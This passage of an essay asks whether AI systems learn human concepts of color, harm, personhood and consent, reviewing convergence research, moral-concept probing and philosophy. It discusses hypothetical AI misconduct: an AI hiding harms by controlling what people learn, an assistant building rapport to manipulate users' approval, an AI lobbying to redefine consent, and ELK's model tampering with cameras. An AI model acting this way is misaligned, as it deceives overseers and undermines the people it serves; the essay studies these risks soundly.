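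The masked autoencoders are closer to the case we care about, since they learned without words. But they learned from digital photographs, and engineers design cameras around human vision. A photograph records three numbers at each point, roughly for red, green and blue light, so it lacks most of what the four-band machine would record. People also chose what to photograph. It isn't surprising that a network trained on pictures made for human eyes arranges colors somewhat as humans do.

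A better test would use cameras that record dozens of narrow bands of light, including some invisible to people. Researchers could train a network on these images without captions, give it a few labeled examples of a human color, and see whether it extends the color to new surfaces as people do or follows a rule like the one about b2. A similar test for harm might train a model on medical readings, bank transfers and people's movements, with no written descriptions, and then give it a few examples of harm. The model would probably learn to identify broken legs and emptied accounts. Researchers would learn more from how it classified two identical transfers of money, one a gift and the other made under a threat that the data didn't record.

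## Do AI systems come to share human concepts as they improve?

Two hypotheses suggest that the world itself leads different learners to the same categories. If so, a network trained only on medical readings and bank transfers might still learn something like the human concept of harm.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, from Wentworth's research program, holds that a short summary of most physical systems is enough to predict their effects elsewhere. It also holds that many kinds of mind will learn to use the same summaries, which are mostly everyday human concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of the program, separates this claim from a particular mathematical account of the summaries. The theorems about natural latents show that if a concept meets certain conditions, another agent's variables must determine it. They don't show how many human concepts meet those conditions.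 Wentworth also treats whether human values are natural as a separate question from whether the things people value are.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks that learn from either come to model the same world behind them.

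### Counting shared neighbors

A network turns each input into a list of numbers. We can compare two networks by checking which inputs each one gives similar lists. We can't compare the lists themselves number by number, because the fifth number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other's.

The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the fraction of an item's nearest neighbors that two models share, averaged over all items. Suppose we give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, and find each item's two nearest neighbors in each model. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, the neighbors in the vision model might be photographs of a dog in the snow and a surfer on a beach. For its caption, the neighbors in the language model might be the captions of the dog in the snow and a cat on a sofa. The models share one neighbor out of two, so this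 item scores 0.5.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more visual tasks were more alike. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with vision models, even when neither had learned from the other's kind of data. The highest scores were only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for picking neighbors at random. They left open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

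"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect AI systems' representations to converge. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The paper also proves a result about an idealized world in which every event has its own distinct picture and description. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In the idealized world, the similarity such a network assigns to two events approaches the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict (log 4, for example, if four times as often). This number is the same for pictures and descriptions, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions end up with the same similarities, apart from a constant.

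Real observations lose information. In the four-band example, surfaces A and B are different but give human eyes the same reading. Huh and colleagues accept that this loss limits how far two networks can agree.

### How much of the agreement is real?

Larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity even if they have nothing in common. Representing each input with more numbers leaves more room for chance resemblance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks get more chances to match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures and remeasuring similarity. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffles beat. If a pair of models scored 0.4 and this threshold was 0.3,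 the corrected score would be (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA compares the overall pattern of similarities across all the items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks come to agree on which items are neighbors. The overall pattern may still be converging to some extent. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that the corrected CKA trend kept its direction in the middle and last layers when the data were prepared as in the original study, and concluded that the question remains open.

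*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison mixes two differences. Nearest-neighbor measures cover small regions and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole set and depends on numerical similarities. To cover the whole set without comparing distances, You and colleagues found the shortest network connecting all the items in each model, then counted the links that the two networks shared. After the correction, better models shared more links as well as more neighbors. The agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match, but their distance tests could be very strict. At the middle setting, a 1% mismatch cuts the weight of a shared link to about 0.37, and two people rating how similar things are would probably fail that test too.

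In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why models might place the same things near each other but at different distances. Models may agree on which attributes a thing has but weight them differently. For example, two models could both represent a lie to a patient as medical and deceptive, and so place it near the same cases, but one could place it closer to other lies because it gives deception more weight. Bangachev and colleagues also found that models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. If the same is true of situations, agreement about harm will be weakest in unusual ones.

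### Cars in the same pose

The original comparison used only 1,024 pictures. If a set has only two cars, both models will probably pick one as the other's neighbor because nothing else is close. In a set of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by increasing the number of pictures to 15 million while still counting only each item's ten nearest neighbors. The agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the drop to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbors among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand.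 Koepke and colleagues also think the larger test measures finer distinctions. When they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement held steady. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently.

Poor captions could explain some of this. Koepke and colleagues wrote much longer captions for another set of pictures, which increased agreement, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words. They also found that recent language models no longer agreed more with vision models as they got better at reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that agreement does keep rising in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, although it stays well below the agreement among vision models or among language models. *Platonic Representations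 under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrected for differences in how a language model represents several captions of the same scene, and this changed which models ranked highest.

Broad agreement may not be enough for two models to share a value concept. Both could group assaults with thefts and still disagree about whether a payment made under threat belongs with thefts or gifts.

But a low neighbor score doesn't prove that a human concept is missing, because a system can organize things differently from us and still keep everything we need for a translation. For the four-band machine, surface A's nearest neighbor is D, because A and D differ by only 0.1 in two bands, while A and B differ by 0.2 in three. People see A and B as identical. So if we count one neighbor, the machine scores zero on A, although it can compute the human color exactly.

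### Models that predict the effects of actions

Most of these networks only represent pictures or sentences, but an agent also needs to predict what its actions will do. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that do this in five simple simulated environments, with tasks such as steering through a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope. Each model had a fixed vision network and a second network, the predictor, that learned to predict the vision network's output after an action. The predictors all had the same design, but the vision networks differed.

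Li and colleagues compared the predictors with one that planned well. During training, predictors attached to two quite different vision networks, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to it in most environments. Early in training, the predictors were mostly less alike than the vision networks that fed them, and they grew more alike later, so their similarity didn't just come from the vision networks. Li and colleagues also used a small adapter to join layers from two predictors, and for several pairs of good models, the combined model could still plan nearly as well.

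The exception was a model that used ResNet, an older vision network with a different architecture. Its predictor never came to resemble the others. This might be because it was generally worse at planning, but in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than a model whose predictor closely resembled the reference (72%). A system can therefore do about as well at a task without organizing the world in the same way. None of these environments contains anyone who could be harmed, so the results don't show whether harm would be one of the shared categories.

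### Everyone agrees about dragons

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share a great deal of structure but reject the conclusion that this structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. In a model of English, "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster". The same is true of the Portuguese words and of pictures of these creatures, so the models agree even though dragons do not exist.

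Ramidi and Scharp think texts and pictures share patterns because the people who make them experience the world in similar ways. They note that many theorists think words like "good" aren't about the world at all, or aren't about anything fundamental. If harm were something people project onto the world, networks that learned from people would probably still agree about it. So convergence between networks can't settle the dispute between realists, dispositionalists and projectivists. Convergence is evidence that an AI could work out how people use a concept, but much weaker evidence that the concept refers to anything.

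Even if a shared internal state refers to something, we may not be able to tell what from its place among other states. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a state becomes active when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse is a mistake. But the state correlates even better with the category "dog, or horse in bad light", and on that interpretation there is no mistake. Two networks could have the same state with the same neighbors, and we still wouldn't know which category it represents.

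One answer is that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. Biological functions come from evolution, but Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that a system can also acquire functions by learning from feedback. This helps with the horse case, since a dog detector that responds to horses will usually do its job badly. It is less reassuring about harm, because a model trained on raters' approval may end up representing only what looks bad to raters. Boyd's theory of reference has the same problem.

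### Looking for harm inside a model

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) also looked directly for moral concepts in 14 open models. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, of which care is the closest to harm. For each concern, they gave each model about 200 short scenarios, averaged the model's internal states, and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The result for care is a direction in the space of internal states, and the further a new text lies along it, the more strongly the model associates the text with care.

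They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled. All five directions separated labeled posts from comparison posts in all seven of the models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so the structure came from predicting text. But the separation was modest, with a maximum of 0.71 standard deviations for sanctity in one model. At that separation, a labeled post would score higher than a comparison post only about 69% of the time, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Even these figures come from whichever layer worked best.

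The directions affect what models say. Yu and colleagues used a technique called steering, in which they added a direction to a model's internal state as it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. A model's questionnaire scores may not match its conduct, but this result is better evidence that the model uses the information than a correlation would be.

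Other researchers have used similar methods on harmful requests. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) combined directions for several narrower kinds of harmfulness into one main direction. Steering along it nearly eliminated harmful responses to a set of prompts designed to get around safety training. According to *HARC* (2026), models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from whatever makes them refuse it. This fits the distinction between having a concept and being motivated by it. However, "harmful" in this research describes requests that a model should refuse, a different category from events that make someone's life go worse, such as an undiscovered betrayal.

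*The Pain Axis* (2026) shows how hard it can be to say what a direction represents. It reports a direction for pain that becomes active when users insult or dismiss a model. Steering along it made models choose harmful options over harmless ones, without reducing the factual accuracy of the larger model tested. But without steering, the model never made the harmful option its first choice in 140 conversations with abusive users. Steered models also chose relief less often than unsteered ones when it had no drawback, which would be odd if they were in anything like pain. One apparent sign of relief-seeking was nearly as strong when researchers added a random direction instead. The direction clearly changes behavior, but these results don't establish that it represents pain.

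None of these results shows that models match people on hard cases. Yu and colleagues kept only posts that had a single label and that the labelers were confident about, so they tested the cases people agree on most easily. A harder test of the concept of harm would need to include cases like a lie that benefits a contented patient, and to record how much people disagree about them.

### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

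Like the systems in the color experiments, nearly all of these networks learned from material that people made, and even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed. The evidence therefore supports the view that people's concepts can be recovered from systems that learned from people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a further bias, that researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans.

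Chess provides a partial test of whether AI systems develop human concepts without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2022 that its network had come to encode many human chess concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues later searched the network for concepts that human games seemed to lack. They showed four top grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated some of these concepts, and the grandmasters then got better at finding its moves in new positions of the same kind.

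People could learn at least part of what the machine had discovered, which is encouraging for translation. The result also shows that a capable system may develop concepts that people don't have. But chess is an unusually favorable case for translation. AlphaZero and the grandmasters play on the same board, by the same rules and with the same goal, so many of the same features are useful to both.

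An AI with aims of its own may share fewer of our concepts. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that must do many different tasks, and they acknowledge that a system with a narrow purpose might do better with shortcuts. Suppose an AI that runs a company cares only about the company's growth. It would need to predict when people will complain, sue or quit, so it would benefit from a category of things people object to when they find out about them. In ordinary records, this category overlaps heavily with harm. But the AI might gain nothing from representing harms that nobody will ever discover, and it could increase the number of such harms by controlling what people find out. If it revised its categories to suit its purpose, it might still predict objections very well but gradually lose the distinction between preventing a harm and hiding it.

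## Do harm, person and consent all depend on human perception in the same way?

An AI that predicted complaints instead of harms would have the wrong concept of harm. We need an account of harm to say what it had left out, but philosophers don't agree on what harm is, or on what persons and consent are. Color is a useful guide to these concepts only if they depend on people in roughly the way red does.

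### Worse off than what?

The most popular account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, compares what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise. In the precise version given in *Harm* (Hanna 2015), an event is harmful overall for someone if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. The closest possible world is roughly the one that differs from ours only as much as it has to.

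*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. With either drug, 80 patients out of 100 survive, but the first kills nobody, while the second kills 20 people, about 10 of whom would have recovered untreated. The paper uses the example to show that an AI would miss this difference if it recorded only who took which drug and who survived. Autopsies would show that the second drug killed 20 people, but not which of them would have lived without it.

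Richens and colleagues measure harm by comparing each person's outcome with what they would have got from a default action, here no treatment. They average the losses to get harm and count the gains separately as benefit. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the first drug has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both raise average survival by 0.3, so an AI that maximizes survival has no reason to prefer the safer one. Using data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues calculated that a dose slightly below the most effective one would reduce harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

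They also proved a general result about goals that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Under mild assumptions, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that an AI pursuing such a goal does needless harm, even if it retrains after the change. The proof relies on their counterfactual definition of harm, so it won't persuade someone who rejects that definition. But anyone who accepts it should want the AI to have a causal model of what would have happened to particular people.

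We could draw up a list of core beliefs about harm like Johnston's list for canary yellow:

- Paradigms: some of the things we treat as standard examples of harm, such as broken legs, really are harms.
- Welfare: whatever harms someone makes their life go worse for them in some way.
- Difference: if something harmed you, you would have been better off without it.
- Concealment: people can suffer harms that they never find out about.
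- Reasons: if an act would harm someone, that is a reason not to do it.

The counterfactual account treats Difference as core, but Difference conflicts with Paradigms. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The account also implies that if Batman thinks about giving Robin some golf clubs and then keeps them, he harms Robin, because Robin is worse off than he would have been. Few people would call that harm.

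Bradley concluded that the concept of harm should "go the way of phlogiston". In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg instead keep Welfare and drop Difference. They say that an event harms someone if it adversely affects their well-being, and leave "adversely affects" unanalyzed. A stock market crash, for example, can adversely affect the economy even if something just as bad would have happened without it. Their analysis seems right, but like the circular definition of red, it is little help to an AI that doesn't already know what counts as an adverse effect.

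### Tips, golf clubs and a self-driving car

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) offer a more detailed repair in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. To test whether the heart attack caused Batman's death, they ask what would have happened without it while holding fixed some actual facts, including that the cannonball didn't kill him. Batman would then have survived, so the heart attack was the cause.

They also require the outcome to be worse than a default level of well-being. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to have none, and Batman does him no harm by keeping them. But if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season for years, his default might include them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

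Like the weights that human eyes apply to bands of light, the default depends on people, and an AI can learn it by studying them. An AI that knows everything about a waiter's bank account still can't tell whether a missing tip was a harm unless it knows what people in that country expect. However, people sometimes disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues think this is why people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life.

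The AI's ontology can also change its verdict about harm. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him much more. If the model contains only these two options, the car harmed Bob, but its manufacturer can say that the alternative was worse. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, the manufacturer's defense fails in a model that includes this third option. So an AI could predict every injury correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because it had no variable for warning the driver. Thieme similarly argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that a situation raises a question about what is good for someone, and that only some acts are relevant alternatives for answering it.

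Better physics might make harm more difficult to identify. If the world is as chancy as our best theories suggest, almost anything could have happened if someone hadn't had a heart attack, though most of the possibilities are extremely unlikely. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that on the standard approach to counterfactuals, this leaves every event's value for a person indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. The counterfactual account of harm can avoid this only by ignoring the extremely unlikely possibilities. People do that without thinking, but an AI that represents the world in quantum terms would need a rule for it.

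Other philosophers compare people with how they were before. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates being in a harmed state from being harmed by someone. Suppose Al breaks Tim's nose, and someone else would have broken it if Al hadn't. Whether or not Al harmed him, Tim has a broken nose and is in a harmed state. Unruh thinks that someone is in a harmed state if their life contains things that are bad for them, or if it has fewer good things in it than before. The first condition covers a child born with a painful illness, who has never been better off, and the second covers a brilliant professor who loses a few IQ points to a drug.

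These accounts require an AI to represent different things:

| Account | Tim's nose, which someone else would have broken | Robin's missing golf clubs | What the AI must represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off than otherwise | No harm | Harm | What would have happened |
| Caused to fall below a default | Harm | No harm, unless he could expect them | Which process caused the outcome, and what people expect |
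| Badly off, or worse off than before | Harm | No harm | The person's past, and where good lives end and bad ones begin |

### Experiences or interests?

All these accounts leave open what makes someone better or worse off. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain. If so, an undiscovered betrayal that never affects the victim's feelings is harmless, and Concealment is at best half true. An AI would then need to represent people's experiences but not whether their friends were loyal. It would also have to recognize pleasure, and it is hard to say what the pleasures of eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* mentions the reply that colors also differ greatly but are all colors.

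On a desire theory, the betrayal harms the victim if they wanted a loyal friend, because that desire went unfulfilled whether they knew it or not. The AI would have to represent what people want and whether they actually get it. On an objective list theory, some things, such as friendship, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. The AI would need to know what is on the list, which no record of people's feelings or desires could settle.

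The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm as an adverse effect on someone's interests, which he called "distinguishable components of a person's good or well-being". He thought that a person's interests add up to one overall interest. Perry (2003) disagrees in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, and discusses a case in which a careless taxi driver crashes on the way to the airport and breaks a passenger's leg. The passenger misses the flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. An AI that gave each person a single welfare score would record the taxi crash as good for the passenger. To record that the passenger was also harmed, it would have to represent the broken leg separately from the passenger's survival.

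Different theories of harm resemble different theories of color. Hedonism about harm is like Palmer's view that color is a property of our experiences. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, defines subjective theories of well-being as those on which a thing is good or bad for you only if you have a certain attitude toward it, or would have it under ideal conditions. These theories are close to dispositionalism about color, and objective list theories are close to realism. But these comparisons are only about well-being. Whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed Batman doesn't depend on human responses, and an AI with no interest in people could answer that question.

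### Which one is Ann?

To represent someone as worse off than last year, a model has to treat them as the same person in both years. Locke, in *Of Identity and Diversity*, called "person" a forensic term, one we use to decide who is accountable for what. He thought that consciousness makes someone the same person over time. In his example, if a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the resulting person would look like the cobbler but be accountable for what the prince had done. An AI that tracked only bodies would hold that person accountable for the cobbler's past actions instead.

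But we care about more than accountability. People can wrong newborns, even though newborns aren't accountable for anything. An AI might therefore need one variable for beings who are accountable for their actions and another for beings with moral standing.

Derek Parfit thought that facts about persons consist in more specific facts, a view called reductionism. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) says most of us think that being a person, rather than a mere animal, just means having properties such as rationality, which come in degrees. But when we think about our own future, we assume that any future person must be either us or someone else. Parfit (1971) rejects this assumption in *Personal identity*. He argues that we talk about identity as all-or-nothing, although the underlying facts are matters of degree. These facts include psychological connections, such as remembering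 an experience or carrying out an earlier intention.

Suppose a hospital copies Ann's mind into two new bodies, and her old body dies in the process. The two people who wake up, Beth and Cath, both remember Ann's childhood and plan to finish her novel. On a scale from 0 to 1, each has a psychological connection to Ann of 0.95, so the degree of connection doesn't determine which one is Ann.

1. She can't be only Beth or only Cath, because nothing favors one over the other.
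2. She can't be both. If Ann is Beth and Ann is Cath, then Beth is Cath. But Beth can catch a cold while Cath stays well, so they are two people.
3. Perhaps she is neither, and the procedure killed her. But suppose Cath's copy had failed. Anyone who thinks people can survive copying would then say that Ann had survived as Beth. It is hard to believe that Ann died because something went right in another room.

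Some people doubt that anyone could survive copying. Parfit's usual version avoids this doubt by having surgeons transplant each half of a brain into a different body. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so someone could plausibly survive as one transplanted half. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, adding the other half only puts more "you-ish stuff" in the world, and this can't turn survival into death. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit says that real split-brain patients first drew him into philosophy. Tests on these patients can show what each half of the brain sees and does separately.

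The degrees of connection don't seem to give an AI the answer. If it counts anyone above 0.5 as Ann, then Beth and Cath are both Ann, which is impossible. If it picks whoever has the stronger connection, Beth and Cath tie. A slightly better scan might break the tie by raising Beth to 0.96, but a difference of 0.01 seems too small to determine whether Ann is now in Beth's room or Cath's.

*What Matters in Survival* separates two claims in Parfit's 1984 book: it can be indeterminate whether someone is the same person, and identity isn't what we should care about. Parfit thinks we should care about psychological connectedness and continuity instead, and Ann has plenty of both with each copy. David Lewis tried to preserve the common-sense view that identity matters too. On his account, two people shared Ann's body all along, and the procedure separated them. An AI that accepted this couldn't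 count the people in the waiting room on Monday without knowing whether anyone would be copied on Tuesday. Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that Lewis's attempt fails.

An AI that tracked only degrees of connection would have every fact about Ann that Parfit recognizes, but no single answer to "which one is she?" The four-band machine only needed a list of human weights, but we can't give the AI such a list for Ann, because people have no settled answer for it to match. Someone who thinks persons are simple subjects of experience would say the AI has lost information. On that view, Ann may really have gone with Beth, even if no test could show it.

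We could again list some beliefs that seem to be core:

- Paradigms: ordinary adults are persons.
- Standing: others can wrong a person.
- Accountability: a person can be responsible today for what they did last year.
- All or nothing: any future person is either me or someone else.
- Independence: whether I survive depends on what happens to me, and not on what happens in another room.
- Concern: I have a special reason to fear a future pain if it will be mine, and not if it will only be felt by someone like me.

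Ann's case makes it hard to keep both All or nothing and Independence, and Parfit would also revise Concern. Paradigms and Standing are unaffected. So if we are as tolerant about persons as Johnston was about color, persons still exist, and the AI's model contains them.

Tolerance doesn't answer every practical question about Ann. If she owed $10,000, Beth and Cath might owe $5,000 each, or $10,000 each, or nothing. Tolerance also doesn't settle whether the hospital harmed her. If neither copy is Ann, the hospital killed her, but if what matters has survived twice, she may have lost very little. A court could make a rule about the debt, much as Hardin thought we could adopt a convention about which chip is pure green. But a ruling that the hospital killed Ann, unlike the choice of chip, could send someone to prison, and it would be strange to settle by convention whether someone has died.

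The closest comparison from color is pure green, where the underlying facts also vary smoothly and don't determine a boundary. But the problem of Ann's identity doesn't come from how she looks to anyone, since Beth and Cath could be alone and still wonder which of them, if either, was Ann.

### Consent is something people do

Suppose that before the procedure, Ann signed a form agreeing to an operation the following week. Whether a surgeon may now operate on Beth depends partly on whether Beth is Ann and partly on what consent is. Consent could be a state of mind, an act of communication, or both.

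Suppose Alice decides to let Bob borrow her bicycle, but he takes it before she tells him. He has her consent if consent is a state of mind, but not if it is an act of communication. If Bob instead asks first, and Alice says "of course" while privately refusing, the reverse is true. If consent requires both, he doesn't have it in either case.

The choice matters for an AI that predicts people well. If consent is only a state of mind, the AI might be entitled to take the bicycle without asking, because it already knows that Alice is willing. If consent requires communication, the AI has to ask, however sure it is of the answer. To recover the first concept, it needs a model of what people intend to allow. To recover the second, it needs to know what people said or did and what that meant to those involved. A perfect scan of Alice's brain wouldn't be enough for this, because it would leave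 out Bob's side of the conversation.

Consent also depends on rules. Where people can agree to surgery at 18, a patient's signature has no legal force until that birthday, although the patient has hardly changed since the day before. A parent can consent for a small child, but a neighbor can't. A boxer can consent to being punched, but in most countries not to a fight to the death. A legislature could change any of these rules, but a law about the word "red" wouldn't change the color of tomatoes.

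Someone who thinks that consent is a state of mind could reply that these are rules about legal consent. Two strangers on an island with no laws could still agree to share a coconut, which suggests that the moral concept doesn't depend on any particular institution. But even the strangers need some shared understanding of what a nod means and whose coconut it is. And in a hospital, where patients often agree to a standard procedure on a printed form, it would be hard to say what a patient had permitted without mentioning any rules.

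Here are some candidates for core beliefs about consent:

- Paradigms: a well-informed adult who freely agrees to a routine operation has consented to it.
- Power: consent can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person.
- Authority: only the person affected, or someone entitled to act for them, can give it.
- Understanding: people don't consent to what they don't understand.
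- Freedom: agreement under threat isn't consent.
- Withdrawal: people can usually change their minds.

Requiring understanding for consent causes the same kind of problem that Revelation causes for color. No patient understands everything about an operation. If full understanding is core to consent, nobody has ever consented to surgery, which conflicts with Paradigms. So consent can require only enough understanding, and an AI that measured each patient's understanding on a scale from 0 to 1 would still need to know how much is enough. Unlike in Ann's case, people have well-developed practices for deciding this, including laws about which risks a doctor must mention.

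### When the AI changes what approval is worth

An AI could also change the situations in which people give consent. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any fixed statement of human values will stop fitting the world once AI systems have changed it. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent before doing anything important, at a time when consent means explicit approval. The assistant then becomes part of people's lives and learns to build emotional rapport, because trusting users are easier to help. Users start to approve things they would never have approved without that relationship. The assistant still has their explicit approval, but it may have undermined their ability to decide for themselves.

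Spizzirri says that the concept of consent has split into explicit approval and unmanipulated autonomy, a distinction that didn't exist when the developers wrote down the value. Retraining on new data about people's preferences wouldn't help, because people would express those preferences in the old vocabulary.

The example is convincing, but I doubt that the distinction is new. Priests, doctors and financial advisers have always been able to take advantage of people who trust them, and courts have long set aside gifts made under such influence. "Explicit approval" seems never to have been a good definition of consent. Approval and consent mostly coincided in the training cases, just as two rules for "ochre" fitted everything the four-band machine had been told. The assistant then produced many cases in which they differed.

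This weaker version of the argument is still worrying, because a persuasive AI could produce something like metamers for consent. A "yes" that a user gives freely and one that an assistant has spent months leading the user toward could be identical in every conversation log. To tell them apart, the AI would have to keep a record of its own influence on the user.

Even with that record, the AI would need a standard for judging the influence. Spizzirri's description suggests asking whether the user would have approved without the relationship. That test is too strict, because people rightly let a trusted doctor do things they would refuse a stranger. The AI would have to distinguish trust it had earned from trust it had produced for its own convenience. That distinction may depend on which reasons for trust are good, and not only on what caused the approval.

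An AI could change the rules as well as the people. Suppose the AI that runs a hospital persuades the government that signing an admission form counts as consent to every treatment. Legally, every patient would then consent to everything. Most people would say this law had changed only what the hospital was allowed to do, so they must have a concept of consent that doesn't simply follow the law. But an AI that learned "consent" from court records after the change might never discover that people have this other concept.

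Relationalism is the theory of color that best fits consent. Someone gives consent to a particular person for a particular act at a particular time, and a signature can be valid under one set of rules and void under another without anyone making a mistake. However, the relation doesn't include an observer. A patient who agrees to an operation helps to make it permissible rather than detecting that it is, whereas deciding that a tomato is red doesn't make it red.

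### Can the theories be mixed?

The analogy with color works best where an AI lacks a variable that it could compute from facts about people. For example, it could work out whether a missing tip harms a waiter or whether a nod counts as agreement. The analogy also works where people have to decide which of their beliefs to give up, since harm, person and consent each seem to involve at least two conflicting beliefs.

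Harm, person and consent don't depend on perception in the way that red does. On some theories at least, harm depends on people's attitudes and expectations, but it also depends on ordinary causation. Our practices may settle who counts as the same person, but only where the underlying facts leave the question open. Consent depends on what people decide, what they say to each other and the rules they live under.

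I think a theory of color could be right about one of these concepts and wrong about another. Locke thought that objects really have shapes but that their colors are only powers to affect us, and these views are consistent. Johnston's test also applies to one concept at a time. Something like dispositionalism could be right about well-being even if it is hopeless about persons, where it requires observers before defining who the observers are.

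We can choose different theories for the descriptive parts of harm, person and consent, such as who remembers what or who signed which form, but we probably need the same theory for their moral parts. All three lists include a belief about how people should treat one another. Harm is a reason against an act, others can wrong a person, and consent can make an act permissible. If the error theory is right, all of these beliefs are false, and if quasi-realism is right, they all express attitudes. It would be odd to think that "you shouldn't harm her" states a fact while "you shouldn't operate without her consent" only expresses disapproval.

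Harm, person and consent also depend on one another, unlike color and smell. A machine could recover human color perfectly without recovering anything about human smell. But an AI that had lost the concept of a person would have trouble with harm and consent, because someone has to suffer the harm or give the consent. If Beth complains that the hospital should never have copied her, the AI has to decide whether she is the person who agreed to the copying.

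## Can people find out what an AI's concept of harm refers to?

Suppose we ask an AI about Beth's complaint and about a thousand simpler cases, and it always answers as people would. The AI might be reporting harm or what people would judge to be harm. The two give the same answers wherever people are right, so we can tell them apart only by using cases where we know people are wrong.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and more pointing won't help, because nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at part of one. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the example to argue that an AI's fluent English doesn't show that its words mean what ours do. Harm is an easier case in one way, because harm and people's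 judgments of it sometimes differ. When many people thought leaded gasoline was harmless, a well-informed AI that reported harm, rather than people's judgments of it, would have disagreed with them.

### Two reporters for one diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that learns to predict what cameras will show. Its developers use it to search for actions that lead to good-looking predicted footage. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have information about the tampering that doesn't appear in the predicted footage. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is how to train the model to report the information it has about events off camera.

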